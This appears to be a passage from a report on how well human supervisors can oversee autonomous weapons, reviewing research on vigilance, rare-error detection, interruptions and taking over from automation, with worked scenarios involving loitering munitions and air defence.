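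Air traffic control is closer to air defence, since controllers watch radar tracks for long periods and must catch occasional dangerous events. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviews 34 studies, 22 of them with professional controllers. In 26 of the studies, physical signals such as brain activity, eye movements or heart rhythm changed with vigilance or time on task.

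The review reports much less about mistakes. Most of the studies took place in simulators, and they differed so much that Aich and colleagues didn't combine their results, so there is no overall figure for how many more conflicts between aircraft a controller misses in the second hour than in the first. Accident records can't easily supply one, because logs don't record lapses of attention and, as Aich and colleagues point out, investigators cannot reconstruct where a controller's attention was in the seconds before a near miss. The same would be true of a weapons supervisor, so a clean record doesn't prove that the crew was paying attention.

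### Remedies that could work on a weapons watch

Stimulants are the easiest remedy to supply, but the evidence for them is inconsistent. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) describes contradictory findings across the whole range of aids, from caffeine to music and brain stimulation, so a single effect size for caffeine would not mean much. Some of the more encouraging drug studies tested modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, on six to 18 pilots at a time. Two of these kept pilots awake for 37 or 40 hours, and the benefits were largely self-reported. These results are useful for sleepy crews but are weak evidence about a rested supervisor 40 minutes into a quiet watch. Being awake is also not enough, because a weapons supervisor mainly needs to decide whether a rare signal is present, rather than react quickly to an obvious one.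 Hemmerich and colleagues report that caffeine affects these two abilities differently.

Feedback can have longer-lasting benefits. Al-Shargie and colleagues report that people who were told about their hits and false alarms performed better, and kept some of the advantage in later sessions without feedback. But in a more recent experiment, *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*, people responded more slowly when they received feedback. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. A laboratory researcher knows it immediately, but a crew may not learn for days, if ever, that it allowed an attack on the wrong target. So feedback is practical in training, or if officers plant known errors in the data during a real watch.

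Cueing, which means warning people that a signal may be coming, can raise alertness quickly. Mackworth's telephone call probably worked in a similar way. A weapon could sound a tone whenever its software classified an object with low confidence. But the tone wouldn't sound for errors made with high confidence, such as labelling a friendly aircraft as a missile, and these are the errors for which the supervisor is most needed.

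A more ambitious idea is to monitor the supervisor's body and respond when attention falls. Two systems in the air traffic control review estimated the controller's workload or vigilance from brain activity and changed the level of automation when the estimate crossed a threshold. One of them raised a vigilance score from 0.42 to 0.51. But researchers tested the systems on only 12 and 14 people, in simulators, and had calibrated them for each person.

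Calibration is a serious obstacle because bodies differ so much. In a study by McGarry and colleagues, a heart-rate measure rose in some people during a vigilance task and fell in others. Many of the systems in the air traffic control review were more than 90% accurate, but mostly when researchers trained and tested them on the same people. One system tested on new people was 64% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

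The same team tried a simpler approach in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026), combining five signals, including heart rate and breathing rate, into one risk index. Among 13 trainees in a simulator, the index changed significantly between the start and end of sessions. Among 38 working controllers, the change over a shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Even a reliable change would show only that the body had changed, not that performance had declined, and the controllers' reaction-time tests did not worsen as a group. Such an index is not yet a reliable basis for deciding whether a person is fit to supervise a weapon.

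Breaks have the best support, though their length and timing seem to matter. Mackworth's half-hour break could restore performance. In another early experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the loss of detections and the slowing of responses. But when McGarry and colleagues asked 32 volunteers to watch a simulated pressure gauge, a single break of 5 minutes and 48 seconds did not help. Over 30 minutes, the volunteers' sensitivity had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91 on a slow version of the task and from 0.86 to 0.84 on a fast one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the break it was 0.91 and 0.85. The initial loss was small, which left little to recover, and the experiment may have had too few people to detect a recovery. It may also be easier to prevent a decline with frequent short breaks than to reverse one later.

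Someone has to cover each break on a weapons watch, so in practice breaks mean rotation. A crew could change the person at the screen every 20 or 30 minutes, before most of the decline has happened. This needs no new technology, but if each person watches for only half the time, every post needs twice as many qualified people. Handovers are also harder than with a pressure gauge, which a new observer can read at once. A new air defence supervisor has to learn which tracks are friendly, what the software has been getting wrong and what the last supervisor was worried about. If an attack starts during the handover, neither person may have a full picture of it.

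## Experiments on catching rare machine errors

Even a rested supervisor at the start of a watch will miss some errors, and will miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Prevalence is the proportion of cases that contain what a person is looking for, so for a weapons supervisor it is the machine's error rate. Making a weapon more accurate may therefore make its remaining mistakes easier to overlook.

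### The 2005 search experiment

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures that imitated X-rayed luggage, with semi-transparent objects overlapping on a noisy background. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%.

Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people learn to stop searching earlier. When almost no pictures contain a tool, an observer can answer "no tool" a little sooner each time and still nearly always be right, until they give up before they would have found a tool. Later researchers added that people also need stronger evidence before they accept that an object is a tool. The supervisor of a reliable weapon has reason to change in the same two ways, because nearly every interruption they consider would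 be a mistake.

### Slips that people can correct

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* offered a less worrying explanation. They suspected that observers often see the rare target but have already pressed the usual "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 people to find a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and gave half of them a key that let them reverse their previous answer.

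| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, correction key, first answers | Missed, correction key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People's first answers showed the usual prevalence effect, but once they corrected themselves, the differences between prevalence levels were no longer statistically significant. Even people without the correction key answered more slowly after missing a rare tool than just before it, although nobody had told them about the miss, so some of them had evidently noticed it.

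For the people without the key, false alarms fell from 0.7% to 0.06% as tools became rarer. Signal detection formulas give them a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 at all three levels of tool frequency, and a criterion (c) that rises from 0.6 to 1.4. But a habit of pressing "absent" too soon would also raise the calculated criterion. These figures are rough because the lowest false-alarm rate is based on about six false alarms.

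Fleck and Mitroff warned against applying their result to every job. Their observers took less than three seconds per picture on average, whereas a radiologist usually spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They recommended letting anyone doing a fast search correct an answer immediately, for example by rewinding the baggage belt. Whether a weapon's operator can correct a decision depends on how much time remains after it. An operator who has let a loitering munition proceed may be able to abort while it is still flying, but an air defence crew may have no time to reverse its decision about an interceptor.

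### Why the effect survived the challenge

Miss rates stayed relatively high when Wolfe's group penalised fast answers, which suggests that hasty key presses don't explain all misses. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people might have delayed the start of their search instead of searching for longer. Eye tracking has since shown that incomplete searching is part of the problem. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look directly at fewer objects as targets become rarer, and they can't correct a miss if they never looked at the target.

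Researchers also tested the habit explanation by making targets extremely common, according to their summary reproduced in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. When 98% of simulated bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms, as if they had lowered their criterion for reporting one. They were no faster to give the usual answer, "present", but became much slower to answer "absent". When the researchers then varied prevalence smoothly over 1,000 trials, the criterion and the time taken to answer "absent" changed with it, while sensitivity stayed the same.

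Training doesn't remove the effect either. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested American screeners on simulated bags. The screeners detected more threats when half of the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect, since mammogram readers in another experiment missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. This result is especially relevant to Fleck and Mitroff's objection because reading a mammogram takes longer than three seconds.

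A newer explanation is that people miss rare targets because their attention lapses, as it also does during long watches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If this is right, making supervisors look for longer may not help much, since their minds can wander during the extra seconds too.

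Fleck and Mitroff were right that some misses are slips, and a correction key is a simple way to recover them. The key is not enough when a supervisor stops looking early, or looks at the error and accepts it.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

In all these experiments people examined the pictures themselves, whereas a weapons supervisor checks a machine that has already examined them. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, who had run the listening experiments on vigilance, studied this kind of supervision with his colleagues Molloy and Singh. In a simplified flight simulation, volunteers did some tasks by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems and occasionally failed to report a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others.

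When volunteers had other tasks besides monitoring, those whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, volunteers detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. The complacent volunteers could probably have caught the failures, but they were attending to other work, which is a sensible choice when the automation seems dependable.

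This suggests giving a weapons supervisor no other duties, so that checking the machine never competes with radio messages or reports. But a supervisor with nothing else to do may still perform poorly. Researchers have to make failures frequent enough to count in an experiment of manageable length, whereas a real crew may wait weeks for one and get worse at watching in the meantime.

Airport screeners now do similar work, using software that marks suspicious areas of a bag. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) examines two kinds of error that such software makes. A false alarm marks something harmless, and a miscue directs the screener to the wrong place. A weapon could make a miscue by correctly recognising a military truck on a road but selecting the bus beside it. A supervisor who checks only whether there is a military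 vehicle in the picture would approve the attack.

*Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) lists military operators of unmanned underwater vehicles, who search the sea floor for mines, among the trained experts who still miss targets. The method in its title, showing an image in segments one after another, could help a supervisor who tends to skip parts of a picture, but it doesn't tell them whether the software has labelled the object correctly.

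### How many errors get past the supervisor

Suppose a weapon nominates N targets, meaning that it proposes them for attack. A proportion e of the nominations are wrong, and the supervisor misses a proportion m of the wrong ones. The number of errors that pass is then

errors passed = N × e × m

The prevalence effect means that m rises as e falls. The next table applies the miss and false-alarm rates of Fleck and Mitroff's observers who had no correction key to a set of 10,000 nominations. Each tool in their experiment is treated as a machine error.

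| Machine error rate (e) | Wrong nominations | Supervisor's miss rate (m) | Errors passed | Sound nominations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 19% | 190 | 20 |
| 2% | 200 | 31% | 62 | 6 |

The most accurate machine, with a 2% error rate, is the safest here, as 62 errors pass compared with 500 for the worst machine. But the supervisor catches only 69% of its errors, compared with 90% for the worst machine. An officer who tested the supervisor with faulty nominations half the time would measure a 10% miss rate and expect 20 errors to pass from the most accurate machine, when the real figure would be about three times as high. A supervisor's test score is therefore hard to interpret unless the error rate in the test is close to the one in service.

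A more accurate machine can also lead commanders to use it more. If they raised nominations from 10,000 to 50,000 because the error rate had dropped from 10% to 2%, the number of missed errors would rise from 190 to 310, even though each nomination would be less likely to be wrong.

When a better machine makes errors very rare, people could miss so many of them that most of the benefit is lost. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a phone game about airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

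Suppose a weapon makes one kind of mistake in 1% of nominations, and engineers reduce it to 0.1%. In 10,000 nominations, the number of mistakes falls from 100 to 10. At the game's miss rates, however, the number the supervisor misses falls only from 8 to 7.3. This is an extreme illustration. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise, and players of a phone game have little at stake. But the game also shows that the frequency of each kind of error matters, as well as the overall frequency. Players often missed the rarest items even though they saw illegal items of some kind far more often. A supervisor who often catches one familiar error can likewise overlook an unfamiliar one.

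None of these miss rates comes from a weapons crew, and a crew might do better or worse. Soldiers have far stronger reasons to be careful than students or players. But people searching for tools could recognize a hammer by its appearance, while a wrongly classified aircraft has the same symbol on the screen as a correctly classified one. A supervisor may also accept the machine's label despite contrary evidence, a problem that didn't arise in the tool searches.

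### Remedies tested in the laboratory

Most attempts to remove the prevalence effect have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including slower responses and pairs of people searching together. The only one that helped was a burst of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. In other experiments, neither showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at nor splitting a display in two reduced the effect.

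Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared spreading known test cases through the work with putting them in one burst. They asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also got 50 extra displays, scattered throughout, that always contained a T and showed its position after they answered. Others got a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

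When Becker and colleagues had people search for both T and O, people improved most on the letter that appeared most often in the test cases, and practice with one letter did little for the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the test cases drew people's eyes towards objects that resembled the tested letter. People did not inspect more objects or change their criterion for reporting a target. Another experiment suggested that the test cases worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

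Practising on test cases is harder to make useful for weapons supervisors, because the cases would have to resemble errors that the weapon will actually make. Engineers can imitate errors they know about, but they would probably have fixed many of those already. A crew that practises on friendly aircraft labelled as missiles may become better at spotting that error but remain poor at spotting a civil airliner labelled as a bomber.

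The obvious alternative is to add a second reader. If two people each missed 31% of errors independently, both would miss only 9.6%, so 19 of the 200 errors in the earlier table would pass instead of 62. But their misses may well not be independent, and Becker and colleagues cite conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces the effect. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost random, so a second person has a good chance of catching what the first one missed. Misses of faint targets were more systematic, so a second person is more likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Two soldiers looking at the same wrong label on the same display are closer to the faint-target case, so a second reader would help more if they had a different source, such as a camera image or a flight plan.

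*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. However, using two readers doubles the staff, on top of the extra people that rotation requires.

Researchers also found that the prevalence effect disappeared when they asked people to point to the object that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But people then pointed to something in every display. When researchers added a second step, asking whether that object really was a target, the effect came back. Designers could similarly have a supervisor pick the most doubtful of the weapon's last ten nominations. That would force a comparison, but the supervisor would still have to decide whether to stop the attack.

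### Planting false targets in live weapons control

Airports already insert test cases into real work. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the item learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take further training. The images also measure performance reasonably well if each screener sees enough of them. A study of about 1.2 million images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, found that each screener had to see roughly 100 before the score was acceptably reliable. Keeping such records can be difficult. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that incomplete and unreliable data limited how American officials could use their screener tests.

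A weapons crew would need many test cases. Becker and colleagues raised prevalence from 10% to 25% by adding 50 targets to the existing 25. If a weapon makes one faulty engagement in 1,000, raising the apparent rate to 10% would take about 110 invented faulty engagements for every 1,000 real ones. The supervisor would have to examine and stop each of them in the same queue as the real decisions.

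The invented engagements could also cause harm. A screener who stops a bag over a projected gun delays a passenger for a few seconds, but an air defence supervisor dealing with an invented error may miss a real one that appears beside it. Crews who know that most faults on the screen are tests may also treat a real fault as another test, or wait to be told it is one. If the false tracks spread to other units that share the same radar picture, someone there could act on them. Engineers would have to keep the tests separate from the real firing controls while making them look exactly like real errors to the crew.

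A safer option is to give the crew a short practice session with frequent machine errors on a separate console just before they take over the live one. The newly trained airport screeners got better at finding rare targets after a session like this with feedback. But they were tested immediately afterwards, and a weapons crew would need the improvement to last through hours in which nothing goes wrong.

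## Experiments on task switching and interruptions

The people who searched for tools or screened bags could finish one picture before they saw the next. A person supervising several weapons often can't, because a second weapon may raise an alert while they are still checking the first one's target. Psychologists study this problem by timing people who alternate between tasks, and by interrupting people during a task to see how well they resume it.

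### Switch cost

In the basic experiment, people do one task repeatedly, then another task repeatedly, and then alternate between the two. They are usually slower when they alternate, and the extra time per switch is called the switch cost.

Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans (2001), in *Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching*, had 12 students sort decks of 24 cards as quickly as they could. Each card showed one or more identical shapes. Students took 1.57 seconds per card on average when they sorted only by the size of the shapes or only by their shading, and 2.09 seconds when they alternated between size and shading. That added 12.5 seconds over the whole deck. A deck of 24 cards has 23 changes of task, so each change cost about 0.55 seconds. The general formula is

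switch cost = [T₁₂ − ½(T₁ + T₂)] / (n − 1)

where T₁ and T₂ are the times for each task done by itself, T₁₂ is the time for alternating, and n is the number of items. When the students had to match two features of each card at once, the switch cost rose to 1.39 seconds. They also made errors on 7.5% of cards when they alternated between these harder rules, compared with 0.7% and 2.5% when they kept to one.

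In a second experiment, 36 other students solved arithmetic problems, alternating either between addition and subtraction or between multiplication and division. Half of them saw the sign for each problem, and the other half saw only the numbers and had to remember which operation came next.

| Switch cost | Signs shown | No signs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 0.06 seconds | 0.51 seconds |
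| Multiplication and division | 0.78 seconds | 1.27 seconds |

Rubinstein and colleagues explained these figures with two mental stages. A person first registers which task is current, and a visible sign speeds this up. The person then activates the rules for the new task and suppresses the old ones, which takes longer when the rules are complicated. The signs saved nearly the same time on easy and hard problems, as expected if the stages are separate, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

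Researchers still dispute why people slow down when they switch tasks. According to *Executive Control of Thought and Action*, the results can be interpreted without special control processes, and Hazeltine (2024), in *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?*, points out that researchers don't agree on what counts as a task switch. But Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues reviewed several designs, including some where people choose when to switch, and consider the slowdown itself highly robust. Monsell concluded in *Task switching* (2003) that a chance to prepare reduces the slowdown but doesn't eliminate it.

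A switch cost of a second or so matters to an air defence crew with ten seconds left, but much less to someone supervising a munition that will circle for another five minutes. The supervisor also applies the same rules to two munitions of the same type, so the switch cost between them may be small. The supervisor's bigger problem is remembering what they had already found out about the first target.

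### Resuming an interrupted task

The resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action on the original task. To explain it, Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed in 2002 that each goal in a person's memory has a level of activation, and that the person pursues the most active one. Activation fades while the person attends to something else, so the old goal may be less active than newer ones when they return. People can counter this by rehearsing the goal before they turn away ("next, check the road for civilians") or by seeing a reminder of it when they return.

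Interrupted people can also resume quickly but in the wrong place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a seven-step task in which each letter of the word UNRAVEL stood for a simple judgement. At U, for example, they reported whether a character was underlined or in italics. The students went through the word repeatedly, and about every six steps the computer made them type a few characters before continuing.

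| Length of interruption | Wrong step chosen just after it | Wrong step chosen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The students almost never showed that they had lost their place. They took about 0.3 seconds longer on the next step after the longer interruptions and were no slower after the shorter ones. The judgements themselves were as accurate as before. After the longer interruptions they sometimes skipped a step, but they more often repeated the one they had just done, which is the safer mistake on a weapons check.

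Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step also primes the next, and that an interruption cuts off this priming. Fading memory can't be the whole explanation, because the 2.8-second interruptions lasted no longer than a normal step.

Other experiments have mostly found the opposite, that people resume slowly but make no more errors. Altmann and colleagues think many of those tasks had richer displays, which let people work out where they had been. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports an experiment in which an interruption did not make people's choices worse overall.

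### Chat messages and missed changes on military displays

The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004), 42 Navy participants supervised simulated missiles and gave them new targets when necessary. A chat box on the same screens carried status reports, instructions and questions such as how many targets had been destroyed. Navy ships already communicated by chat, so Cummings used the questions as a realistic measure of spare attention.

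Cummings told participants, and reminded them during training, that redirecting missiles was their most important task and answering chat questions the least important. Many still answered every question before dealing with an urgent redirection. She classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after a notice to redirect a missile, and these people tended to have lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.29).

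This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The score depended partly on decision time, so people who spent the first ten seconds on chat would tend to score lower almost by definition. The reported p-value of 0.008 also seems too small for 42 independent observations, which would give about 0.06, so the calculation probably counted several sessions per person. Cummings called the analysis exploratory, and her measure of situation awareness didn't change significantly with workload. Her direct observation that service members often kept attending to chat in an emergency, despite being told to ignore it, is better evidence. Investigators of the 2010 Uruzgan airstrike in Afghanistan also discussed chat traffic.

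A supervisor who looks away can also miss changes. Movement normally draws the eye, but if an aircraft turns while the supervisor is looking at another screen, they later see only its new heading and have to remember the old one to recognise the turn. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a change "change blindness".

*Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) tested change blindness with tasks like those of naval command and control crews. Participants had to pick out which of eight objects on a display had changed. They needed two or more attempts on nearly a third of the trials. On 15% of the trials they made three wrong choices and then did no better than guessing. Overall they did far better than chance, since a guess would be right the first time on only one trial in eight. But they were looking for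 a change, and a weapons supervisor may have no reason to suspect one.

The timing of a change also affects whether people notice it. Durlach, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, reported that people detected fewer than half of the icon changes that happened just as they finished another task. A supervisor who looks back at the screen after another task is likely to assume that everything on it was there before.

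### An alert on weapon B during a check on weapon A

Suppose a supervisor on the loop watches two loitering munitions. Munition A has chosen a parked truck and will strike in 90 seconds unless the supervisor stops it. In a full check, which takes a minute, the supervisor confirms that the truck is military, looks for civilians, and then compares the truck's position with those of friendly units.

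| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Munition A selects the truck, and the supervisor starts the check. |
| 30 seconds | The supervisor has confirmed the truck and seen no civilians. Munition B reports a fault. |
| 45 seconds | A bus stops beside the truck while the supervisor is dealing with B. |
| 55 seconds | The supervisor returns to A. |
| 90 seconds | A strikes unless the supervisor has stopped it. |

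The supervisor has 35 seconds left, and the remaining check needs 30. If they remember where they were, they will go on to the positions of friendly units and just finish in time. They will also probably let the strike go ahead, because they looked for civilians before the bus arrived. The interruption therefore impairs noticing first. It also impairs understanding, because what the supervisor believes about the target was true half a minute ago but no longer is.

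A supervisor who resumes in the wrong place may skip the comparison with friendly units and decide on the basis of an incomplete check. Restarting the check to be safe takes 60 seconds, too long for them to act on what they find. They could still abort the strike without finishing the check, but a crew that did so after every interruption would probably abort many sound attacks.

The switch cost of a second or two hardly affects this sequence. The capacity models described earlier would count the 25 seconds that A waited as queueing delay, but they assume that the supervisor then does the work properly. If A needed approval instead, the supervisor would have time to start again, but might not see any need to and could approve the attack based on the old check.

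### Resumption aids, change logs and alert scheduling

The simplest aid is a checklist on the screen that shows which checks the supervisor has finished. It would provide the kind of reminder that supervisors need according to Altmann and Trafton's account, and it should reduce skipped steps. But it could make the problem with the bus worse, because a tick beside "no civilians" would remain after the bus arrived. Designers could clear a tick after a set time, or whenever the supervisor turns to another weapon, but supervisors would then have to repeat more checks.

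Durlach proposed a tool that tells operators what changed during an interruption. In the example, an entry reading "new vehicle beside target, 10 seconds ago" could save the bus passengers. But the software must first detect the bus, and reading the log takes the supervisor's time and attention away from the image. Vallières and colleagues found in 2012 that such a log could make people worse at other parts of a command task, such as classifying objects.

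Designers can also choose when messages arrive. Cummings describes experiments with office software in which instant messages did less harm when they were relevant to the user's work, and when the computer delayed them until the user had finished an important task. For a supervisor, the best time would be while they are only monitoring. The computer can detect which window is open but not what the person is thinking about, so it will sometimes choose a bad moment. It may also withhold a message that turns out to matter. In Cummings's example, a conversation about minor weapons faults on another ship seems irrelevant until a controller has to hand over control of weapons to that ship.

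Scheduling works well for routine reports and questions from headquarters. It can't do much about an alert from a weapon that is about to strike, because delaying the alert uses up the time left to respond. If two decisions are both due within a minute, a second operator who can take one of them would help more than a better schedule. With a supervisor on the loop, the weapons could also hold fire until that person is free, which would in effect put the person back in the loop.

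### From students to trained crews

The times measured in these experiments don't transfer to weapons crews. Students sorted cards by rules they had learned minutes earlier, and trained operators would probably switch faster between tasks they do every day. Crews can also tell one another to wait, or ask a colleague to watch a screen. But the interruptions in the UNRAVEL task were only a few seconds of mindless typing. A second weapon's alert may take minutes and involve similar facts, which the supervisor could confuse with those about the first target.

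Knowing a procedure well doesn't seem to prevent people from losing their place in it. Altmann and colleagues used a familiar word so that every student would know the order of the steps, but the students still made errors. Professionals can too. According to Cummings, air traffic control contacted a Northwest Airlines crew in the middle of a checklist in 1987. The pilots never completed it, tried to take off with the wrong flap setting, and crashed, killing 154 passengers and crew. One accident doesn't show how often professionals make such errors, and the laboratory rate of 4% to 6% may be too high or too low for a crew checking targets.

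Commanders could measure the rate for their own crews in a simulator. An instructor would interrupt a target check halfway through, change something in the scene while the operator was busy with something else, and record whether the operator noticed the change and which check they did next.

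## Experiments on taking over from automation

Someone who takes over from a weapon's software has to continue the software's work, which they may have only watched for hours, whereas a supervisor who returns to a target check after an interruption resumes their own. People who must suddenly take over after watching automation can intervene slowly or wrongly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

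An operator can halt one launch with a single command, and the hard part is knowing when to do it. But if an air defence crew finds during an attack that the software is mislabelling aircraft, halting every launch leaves the base undefended, so the crew has to identify the tracks and choose targets by hand while missiles are still arriving.

### Why watching is poor preparation

People remember information better when they produce it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. An operator who identifies aircraft by hand has to weigh each one's speed, height and heading, and will probably remember the doubtful ones. If the operator only watches software label the aircraft and the software then fails, they don't know which labels to doubt and have to go through the aircraft again.

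The operator may also be unsure what the machine is doing. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation cases to show how cockpit displays left crews with an incomplete picture of the autopilot's state. Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe an unmanned boat that holds its launch position by raising engine power to counter a strong current or seaweed in its propeller. The display shows the boat where it should be. Once the engine reaches full power, the boat starts to drift, and the operator has to take over long after the trouble began.

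Skills also fade, so a crew that hasn't identified aircraft by hand for months will do it more slowly, when it has the least time. Newer crew members may never have learned to do it well. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that when AI replaces a person's analysis, the person risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less.

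### Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris used a navigation task to test how people take over from automation. An expert system, software that imitates a specialist's decisions, did part of the work, and participants kept more control in some conditions than in others. Then the expert system failed and participants had to decide without it. Endsley and Kiris compared how long these decisions took with how well participants had understood the situation.

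People with poor situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of control people kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost, and intermediate levels of control preserved awareness better than full automation did. Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes, including loss of skill, complacency and poorer feedback from the system, and concluded that the most likely was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving it.

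Their participants were students with no second task to distract them. That makes the result more worrying for weapons crews than Parasuraman's finding about complacency, in which volunteers missed the automation's failures mainly when they had other work to do. Even if a commander relieved a supervisor of all other duties, the supervisor could still lose track of the situation because they weren't making any of the decisions.

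### What 18 experiments found together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided a machine's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. They rated a machine as more automated if it did more at one stage or covered later stages.

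Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation by degree and ranked people's results, treating two results as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. A value of −1 means results got worse with every increase in automation.

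| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The correlations measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how many seconds or errors the failures added. After a breakdown, results got worse with more automation in five experiments, showed no clear relation to it in three, and got somewhat better in one.

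The harm seemed much greater when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that compared machines on both sides of this boundary, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. An air defence computer that only labels a track as hostile is on the safer side, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, so its supervisor loses the practice and memory that come from choosing.

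However, the figure of −0.90 rests on little evidence. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis ran both. The explanation is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris, but two laboratory experiments can't establish how steep the loss is.

When the automation broke down in these experiments, it also stopped and people had to do the task themselves, whereas a weapon that has mistaken a bus for a military truck keeps working. Onnasch and colleagues counted mistakes such as following wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, so the situation awareness row of the table is a closer match for a supervisor on the loop. The results in that row are also less consistent, since awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two.

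### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the control rooms of nuclear power plants, doubt that these results apply to professionals. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four used military personnel for a task outside their expertise. Almost all the correlations from those four experiments were zero.

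An experiment may find no effect because it was too small to detect one. One of the four was the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, which had three people for each version of the software. It counts as showing no effect on situation awareness, although lost awareness caused most of the waiting.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined four simulator studies. In one, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. Specialists searched the records and found 17 probable cases of operators falling out of the loop, but after a closer look Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In another, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people handled failures. Most participants in that study were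 engineers working alone, not licensed operators in crews.

In the study at the centre of the dispute, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with four degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

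Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had not tested their claim:

- The part that failed was a valve in the plant, and the software that guided the crews kept working.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were at the time.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
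- Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance during a failure.
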